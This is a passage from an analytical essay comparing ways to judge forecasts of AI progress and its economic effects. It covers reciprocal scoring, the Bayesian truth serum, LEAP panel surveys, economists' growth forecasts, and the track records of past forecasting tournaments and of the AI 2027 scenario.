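Paying people to match a skilled panel motivated them as well as paying them for accuracy did. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group paid for matching did slightly worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that the set-up was closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted a separate panel instead of one another. The questions resolved within a month, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts for 2050.

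For the second test, in August 2020, the researchers asked two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters to estimate how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. This question has no outcome, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, but not the high place it gave to stay-at-home orders.

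The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and those predictions could be checked against actual deaths. Their median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was 110,212, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The error could not be detected from the agreement between the two teams. If both teams underestimate a pandemic for the same reasons, their forecasts will still match closely and earn them prizes.

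Reciprocal scoring can penalize a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose the other team's median for an AI milestone is 55%, and a forecaster has good reasons for 20%. If she reports 20%, her squared distance from the median is 0.12, and if she reports 55%, it is zero. Of the 19 COVID-19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues hope that large teams will share unusual information until everyone has it. Sharing works for facts that people can look up, but less well for unpopular judgments.

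The Forecasting Research Institute used a related idea in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand their opponents well may deserve more trust. But the same pattern could appear even if the people with extreme views were right, because someone with an ordinary view can predict others by assuming they agree with her, while someone with an extreme view who does the same will be wrong.

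#### Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a method meant to reward honest answers from people who think they are in a minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they expect AI to do most office work by 2035. Only 30% say yes, but on average people predicted that 20% would. The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

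yes: ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ +0.41

no: ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13

The minority answer earns more because it was more common than people predicted. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Someone who expects AI to do most office work will usually guess that more people share her view than the rest of the country supposes, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. The full method also gives points for accurately predicting what share of people will give each answer.

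Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to look for correct answers. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes. Those who know it is Harrisburg say no, and they also predict that most people will get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, and the method picks it over the majority's answer. So this kind of score can correct a mistake that most people share if some people know better and know they are outnumbered, but it fails when everyone is mistaken. Nobody in 2026 knows the date of AGI the way many people know the capital of Pennsylvania, and laboratory leaders who sound as if they do may simply be confident.

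### LEAP as its own judge

LEAP uses some of these ideas on live questions about AI. For example, a majority vote of its panel will settle its AGI question. Courts handle vague words similarly when they ask a jury whether a driver was careless. The vote gives the question a definite outcome, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts.

Having the panel vote on the outcome also changes what its members are forecasting. A panellist who is 95% sure that a qualifying system will exist, but thinks there is a one-in-six chance that her colleagues won't recognise it, should answer about 80%. A panellist who thinks such a system has an 80% chance of existing and trusts the panel completely should give the same answer. The panel can also confirm its own mistakes. If its members share too generous an idea of what counts as beating a professional, they will forecast AGI too early and then vote that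 it has arrived.

Another LEAP question caused more trouble. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average answer for that scenario was 23%, and the institute first reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match. A share of votes isn't a probability, and very different beliefs about progress lead to the same share:

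| Chance that progress is rapid | Panellists choosing "rapid" if it is | Panellists choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the first row, where the panel is unanimous and always right, turns the share into the probability that the institute reported.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) compares the survey's question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might reasonably answer 100%. That is her best answer if the score is the absolute error, but if it is the squared error she should answer 51%, for the same reason that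 the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Few people filling in a survey will work this out, so we don't know how the panellists interpreted the question.

One of the LEAP researchers replied in the discussion that the question relied on the panel's collective judgment, in the tradition of proxy and reciprocal scoring, so that accuracy could be rewarded on a question with no other outcome. He accepted that the report hadn't made this clear. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect LEAP's other results.

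The same exchange shows that a vote can do little about a vague scenario. In the slow scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post's author thought this described something close to AGI, but according to the LEAP researcher, some people thought in 2025 that the scenario had already happened.

### Beliefs that already have outcomes

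Advocates of the other standards commonly reply that most useful questions about AI are specific and can be settled soon. In April 2026 LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median member of the public said 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's median in less than three weeks. A pollster could ask ordinary people the same sort of question about next year's adoption figures or test scores, and publish their Brier scores the year after.

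Near-term outcomes can also count for or against beliefs about distant ones. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032. She also thinks an AI system that can do a month of software work unaided is 90% likely by the end of 2028 if AGI is coming by 2032, and 30% likely if it isn't. If that milestone arrives, she should raise her forecast for AGI to 75%. If it doesn't, she should cut it to about 13%. Because she gave these probabilities in advance, we can check in 2028 whether she revises her forecast accordingly. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed specialists on research priorities in AI forecasting, checking forecasts that have only partly resolved ranked among the highest, though only 12 people completed the ratings.

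Some beliefs can be shown to be wrong before the outcome is known. A person who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and a 25% chance by 2035 is wrong whatever happens, because if AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035. White, Schoenfield and even the most extreme permissivist would agree.

People also can't always wait for the outcome before they act. A translator might have the chance to take a $5,000 course that would save her $25,000 if AI takes over most of her work within five years. The course is worth the money if she puts the chance of that above 20%. If she skips it because nobody knows what will happen, she is acting as though the chance were below 20%. Sarma and colleagues compare AI policy to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

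A range of reasonable probabilities can be enough for such a decision. If the translator thinks that anything from 30% to 80% is defensible, she should take the course, because every number in that range is above 20%. If the course cost $12,500, the break-even point would be 50%, which is within her range, so she would still have to choose whether to enrol, but the evidence wouldn't be enough to settle it.

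## Whether the standards answer the same question

A person can believe both that AI models will soon finish a full day's programming unaided and that the US economy will grow at its usual pace until 2030. Benchmark trends bear on the first belief and growth figures on the second, so the two standards can seem to conflict when they answer different questions. To see how much of the conflict arises this way, we can compare the public with the experts on one question about AI capabilities and one about economic growth.

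| Stage | Question | Public's median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | When will an AI model succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks? | 2037 | 2030 |
| Deployment | What share of US work hours will generative AI assist in 2030? | 10% | 18% |
| Economic effect | How fast will the US economy grow each year from 2025 to 2029? | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The capability and deployment questions come from LEAP. The growth question comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in 2026, and the experts in that row are economists. A reader who saw only the top row would conclude that the public badly underrates AI, while one who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the public and the specialists agree.

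### Eight-hour software tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters the capability question, and their median answer was 2028. All three dates look late given the 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR published for Mythos in May 2026. Eight hours is about 2.6 times as long, or about 1.4 doublings. Models would reach it in late October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, in line with recent estimates, or in late February 2027 if it doubles every seven months, close to METR's long-run rate.

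Both dates are extrapolated from one noisy measurement, and METR would have struggled to confirm either with the tasks it had in May. The 50% horizon has been four to eight times as long as the 80% one, so a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of 32 to 64 hours. METR had no tasks that long, and it calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The much longer tasks it added in November should help, but a horizon measured on them may not be comparable with the May figure.

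LEAP's panellists also forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. Combining those forecasts with the dates for reaching eight hours shows how fast each group expected progress to be afterwards.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied time per doubling after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | nearly 8 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | just over 3 years |
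| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 20 months |

(The last column assumes that each group expected eight hours at the end of the year it named.)

When the survey opened in April 2026, the record horizon was an hour and a half, so every group expected it to at least double in the remaining eight months of the year. That pace is close to METR's slowest trend. After 2026, the experts' medians imply less than a fifth of that pace, and the public's less than a tenth. The public therefore disagreed with the experts only about the decade after 2026.

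The panellists may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. People may also give distant answers more readily when a question has no closing date, and some probably pictured real programming jobs, which are messier than METR's tasks. The medians may come from different people, so the implied doubling times describe each group only roughly.

To score these beliefs, we need probabilities instead of median dates. If each group thinks the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does, the public's median of 2037 implies about a 24% chance by the end of 2030, and the superforecasters' median of 2028 implies about 70%. The median expert gives it 50%, and we can assign 95% to METR's trend.

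| Standard | Chance by the end of 2030 | Excess loss of the public (24%) | Excess loss of the experts (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 50% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Median superforecaster | 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| METR's trend | 95% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The public does worse than the experts by the last two standards, so that ranking is fairly safe for this question. How much worse the public does varies sevenfold depending on the standard. The experts' excess loss against METR's trend is also larger than the public's excess loss against the experts.

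### Work hours assisted by AI

The excess loss is smaller on the deployment question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gives a 75% chance that generative AI will assist at least 9% of US work hours in 2030, and a 50% chance of at least 18%. Linear interpolation between those points implies about a 72% chance that the share will exceed 10%. A member of the public whose median is 10% gives the same outcome a 50% chance, so her excess loss is about 0.05.

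The survey's starting point was probably too low. The institute told respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024, a figure from an early version of a research paper. The later version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy's team now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The change matters a lot if people were forecasting growth rather than a level, because the public's 10% was five times the figure they were given, and five times 4.1% is about 20%. The experts' answer would have risen too, so the gap between the groups would remain. But a pollster who scored a new survey against the experts' 18% might be using half the number those experts would give with the right starting point.

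The choice of experts matters even more. Karger's team asked economists about the same quantity and got a median of 10.1% for 2030, which the public's 10% almost matches. LEAP's economists answered much like its other experts, so training in economics probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 18% and 10.1%. The two surveys used different recruitment methods and ran at different times. Neither is obviously the better standard, and our choice between them decides whether we judge the public too sceptical about deployment.

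### Economic growth

Most surveys ask for a single growth forecast, so they can't show whether a sceptic doubts the technology or doubts that it will change the economy. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% a year and another expects 4%. They might agree that rapid AI progress would raise growth from 2% to 10%, but disagree about whether the chance of such progress is zero or 25%. Or they might both give it a 25% chance, but disagree about whether it would raise growth to 10% or leave it at 2%.

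Karger's team designed their survey to distinguish these cases. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the team paid the experts $100 an hour. Each person gave their overall forecasts, the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the forecasts they would make if each kind of progress happened.

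The scenarios are much like LEAP's and describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

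A capability counts only if AI has it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

These are the economists' answers for growth from 2025 to 2029:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting each growth forecast by its probability gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

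which matches the 2.5% that the median economist gave as an overall forecast. The economists therefore think that moderate or rapid progress is more likely than not, at 61%, and still expect fairly ordinary growth. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of chips and electricity. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. That is fast for a rich country but slower than the United States managed between 1951 and 1973.

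#### What the public's 2.4% is worth

The public's median growth forecast was 2.4%. If we take the economists' median and spread as correct, someone with that median has an excess loss below 0.001 on whether growth will exceed 2.5%, so by this standard the public has made no measurable error.

A respondent who knew nothing about AI could have matched the economists' 2.4% by copying the last number on the chart of past growth that the survey displayed. A score based on the median therefore can't distinguish people who answered carefully from people who copied the chart. Karger's team suggest that their forecasters, including the experts, may have relied too much on the historical data.

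Scoring against outside forecasts gives a slightly different result. Karger's team collected nine for the same period from government agencies, banks and others, and eight of them lay between 1.9% and 2.1%. By that standard, both the public and the economists expect too much growth.

#### Jobs and capability in the same survey

Even within a single stage, the public can look more pessimistic than experts on one question and more optimistic on another. In Pew's 2024 survey, the public was far more likely than AI experts to expect fewer jobs. Karger's team asked about the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The public was more optimistic than the economists, expecting 62.0% by 2030 and 60.0% by 2050, while the economists expected 61.0% and 58.3%.

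The two results are compatible. Participation falls as the population ages, regardless of AI, and economists probably know more about that than the public. Pew also compared the public with AI experts, and the AI experts in Karger's survey gave the same 60.0% for 2050 as the public. A writer could therefore cite Pew to show that the public is too gloomy about AI and work, or Karger's team to show that it is too cheerful.

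The scenario probabilities raise a similar problem for capability. Karger's public gave moderate or rapid progress by 2030 a 59% chance, against the economists' 61%, and gave rapid progress alone 18%, against their 14%. If AI can handle almost all five-day software jobs by 2030, it can presumably also succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks. Yet the median member of LEAP's public thought AI was unlikely to reach that 80% before 2037. The two surveys recruited different people, and Karger's respondents may have picked a scenario by its overall feel. Still, the public seems to expect one software milestone seven years later than the experts do, while giving similar probabilities to theirs when asked to choose between descriptions of the world.

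### What the economists disagree about

The same design lets Karger's team test whether disagreement about the economy comes from different beliefs about AI or about what AI would do. They use a variance decomposition like LEAP's, except that it also separates the AI scenarios.

The team first turned each economist's answers into probability curves. For growth, for example, each economist gave a central forecast, a low value that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The team fitted a bell curve to these answers, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They then worked out what each economist's answers implied for slow or moderate progress, treating those two as a single scenario. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of economists gave answers that implied an impossible curve, and the team left them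 out.

The total variance is then

average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

and each part splits again into uncertainty within individual economists' minds and disagreement between economists. The shares are:

| Source of the variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
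| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty that individual economists report in their own forecasts. The rest is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. For growth to 2030, this disagreement is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen.

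The economists' raw answers show why disagreement about the pace of AI has so little effect on their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist thinks rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point, so moving an economist from 6.7% to 20% would raise her growth forecast by about 0.13 points. The economists disagree by much more about growth in the rapid scenario itself, where a quarter expect 2.9% or less and another quarter expect 4.5% or more.

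LEAP's panellists answered similar questions in February 2026. They gave rapid progress a higher chance than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. If beliefs about AI drove the economic forecasts, we would expect those forecasts to have differed too.

#### Merging slow and moderate progress

The decomposition has a weakness that favours this conclusion, because it merges slow and moderate progress and so counts any disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. That disagreement is large. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a 16.8% chance or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more.

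As a rough estimate, moving 43 points of probability from moderate to slow progress lowers expected growth by 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.26 points. The table implies that economists' central forecasts within a scenario have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which would put the quartiles about 0.8 points apart. Since variance depends on the square of such differences, the merged scenarios might account for about a tenth of the disagreement classed as economic in the table. That would make the share for disagreement about AI several times larger, but most of the disagreement would still be about economics.

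Karger's team also acknowledge that two people who both chose the "rapid" scenario may have imagined different AI systems, so some disagreement about AI may not show up in people's choice of scenario. They think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

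### "The disagreement is about the AI"

Tom Cunningham, an economist who works on AI, holds the opposite view. Karger's team quote his claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, economists mostly agree about what very capable AI would do but disagree about whether anyone will build it.

His main evidence is the range of published growth forecasts. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 of them with their assumptions. The lowest, from Acemoglu's paper, is 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. The highest is 30, from an Epoch AI model whose lead author says he doesn't personally expect that much. A range this wide is hard to explain by disagreement about how fast firms reorganise.

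Different assumptions about how many tasks AI will automate help explain the gap. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI can affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives his 4.6% of tasks. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume in a 2024 model that machines can do every task within 20 years, and growth in that model reaches about 18% a year. Economists whose assumptions differ this much can agree on every economic mechanism and still get very different answers.

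But the assumption about tasks explains only part of the gap. If AI took over every task and Acemoglu's average cost saving of about 14% stayed the same, his formula would give a gain of about 14% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. That is 20 times his published figure but still far below 18%. Acemoglu's formula is meant for modest changes, and machines that could do everything would presumably save more than 14%. Korinek and Suh also let the economy keep building machines to replace scarce workers, which his formula leaves out. So part of the gap comes from how the economists model growth. Acemoglu's 23% is also an assumption about what firms will find profitable to deploy, and has little to do with what AI can do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise traces the gap to three questions, only the first of which is about what work AI can do.

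Cunningham's stronger argument against the survey is that its respondents may not have taken the rapid scenario seriously. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years before really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He then concluded that things would go "bananas". If an economist who studies AI took two years to get that far, a respondent with eight hours and a chart of past growth may well have just adjusted the historical trend slightly upwards. The economists' median of 3.3% in the rapid scenario would then reflect a failure to imagine the scenario more than a considered opinion about its effects.

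The economists' written explanations are some evidence that at least some of them had thought about a very different world. They named specific obstacles, and some worried that mass unemployment or unrest would hold growth back. The AI experts presumably find powerful AI easier to imagine, yet for the same scenario they forecast growth of 3.7% up to 2030 and 5.3% by the late 2040s, which is higher than the economists' forecasts but far below 18%. The scenario is also not quite the one Cunningham has in mind. It covers AI that surpasses people at most tasks, and the effect on growth could be much larger once AI can do everything people can. Karger's team accept that their scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs about AI.

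Cunningham is probably right about the extreme published forecasts, which rest on very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Karger's team is probably right about economists who expect something between slow progress and AI that beats people at most tasks. Most of the people whose median forecasts serve as standards are in that group. A further jump in benchmark scores would do little to change these economists' growth forecasts.

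### Disagreement that remains on the same question

Matching the questions by stage removes the most puzzling part of the conflict. Fast benchmark progress and modest growth are compatible, and most economists in the Chicago survey believe in something close to both. METR's chart therefore doesn't refute someone who expects ordinary growth until 2030, and ordinary growth wouldn't justify the belief that AI has stopped improving.

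People who answer the same question still disagree a lot. LEAP's experts and superforecasters had the same definition of the eight-hour milestone and the same record of past horizons, but their medians were two years apart. METR's trend puts the milestone earlier than either median. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement about AGI that definitions don't explain to three questions: whether present methods can keep improving, how fast the economy will absorb AI, and how quickly AI might speed up its own development.

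Economists' forecasts can differ from each other by as much as the effect they are trying to predict. In the slow scenario, the median economist expects 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, and in the rapid one 55.0%, so faster AI would lower participation by about 4.2 points. Within a given scenario, the economists' central forecasts for that year also have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The public's median in the rapid scenario is 57.7%, which is 2.7 points above the economists'. Many economists' forecasts are further than that from the economists' median, so the gap is too small to show that the public is wrong.

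## Which standard has predicted AI progress best so far

When two standards disagree, it helps to know how each has done on questions whose answers are now known. The largest set of such questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Forecasts from Metaculus, LEAP and several smaller projects can now be checked too, including a few about money.

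### The 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 169 people. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the probabilities they had put on four things that AI went on to do:

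| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

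Both groups expected much slower progress than happened. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, a forecast of 8.6% has 0.84, and a guess of 50% has 0.25. The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent mistakes, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022.

The experts look more accurate than the superforecasters in this table, but their better AI forecasts may owe as much to enthusiasm as to knowledge. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air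 captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The institute also put the questions to a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This is the best evidence so far that experts are a better guide than the public when outcomes are unknown. But the score combines AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so it doesn't show how far behind the public was on AI, or whether the public expected too much or too little.

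#### Why simple rules did well

Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two rules that need no expertise, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly what you would expect from averaging. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

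The choice of questions explains part of this. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Suppose a tournament has questions on 20 disasters, each with a true 5% chance of happening. The no-change rule gives each disaster 0%, and a well-informed forecaster gives each 5%.

| Disasters that happen | Average Brier score of the no-change rule | Average Brier score of the forecaster |
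|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0475 |
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.0925 |

There is a 36% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the rule scores better than the forecaster even though it wrongly treats them as impossible. If one does happen, the forecaster scores only slightly better. A few dozen questions of this kind can't distinguish a good forecaster from a rule that always rules disasters out.

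The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose more than even the experts thought likely. Its respectable overall record comes from the other questions, so that record is not evidence that AI will stop improving.

### Test scores a year or two ahead

#### Steinhardt's contest and Metaculus

Forecasters in other contests from the same period also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the best MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. Sarma and colleagues report that, over the two years of the contest, the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers'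 forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

Metaculus did less well in a larger test. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had resolved clearly by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

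Prieto used a logarithmic score, in which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole allowed range scores zero. The Metaculus forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about quantities, and about 30% of its forecasts scored below zero. Despite the prize money, the crowd only narrowly beat chance. In Metaculus's own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, from the same year, the forecasts were significantly better than chance but still worse than the site's average.

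These results are old. Most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, and Prieto doubts that some of the indicators had much to do with AI, such as a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Since then, at least one prominent Metaculus forecast has probably turned out too early. The site once gave a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and that date passed without the question resolving. Perhaps the video game requirement is the reason, and in any case half of all medians for dates should turn out too early.

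#### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better on 2025. Around the end of 2024 an organisation called AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were about as bullish a group as one could find. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

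| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

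Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81%. That is almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated respondents, but only about 130 to 150 people per question gave usable ranges, and five outcomes is a very small sample.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was still running. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The largest error was on Cybench, where respondents who gave reasons tended to cite the benchmark's difficulty rather than extend its existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The one clear overestimate,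 on SWE-bench Verified, may be due more to that benchmark's faulty tests than to AI's performance.

The same people did worse on a question that depended on both AI capability and a company's judgment. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

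#### LEAP's first misses

LEAP's experts have already badly underestimated progress on one benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

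A reader's comment on the institute's article makes the miss look smaller. The hard section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that can solve 14% of such problems in general would get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The question counts the best score by any model, so the chance of a lucky result is higher than that. The experts' forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to measure well by how much.

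LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 have fared similarly. METR's May figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than 80% of the rise that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

Both of these questions ask for the highest score reached by December 31, so until then only a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong. A mid-year tally of LEAP's misses would therefore contain only underestimates even if the panel had no bias. The 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's contest are better evidence of a bias because their questions had reached their deadlines.

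#### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent in 2027, with enough numbers that its writers could later grade it. For each prediction, they estimated the pace of real events relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and at 65% a change the scenario expected to take 13 months takes 20.

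The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted.

The 65% figure depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. METR's time horizon moved at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph that was published with the scenario and contained an error.

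In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, summarized as 75% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The increase doesn't show that AI had sped up relative to the scenario, because they had also dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench.

One of the scenario's weakest predictions was how much AI would speed up AI research. In the comments on a critical article at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low mark came mostly from a lower estimate of the initial speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is right. But Naam finds that the gap between the scenario's task lengths and OpenAI's internal data widened between June and October.

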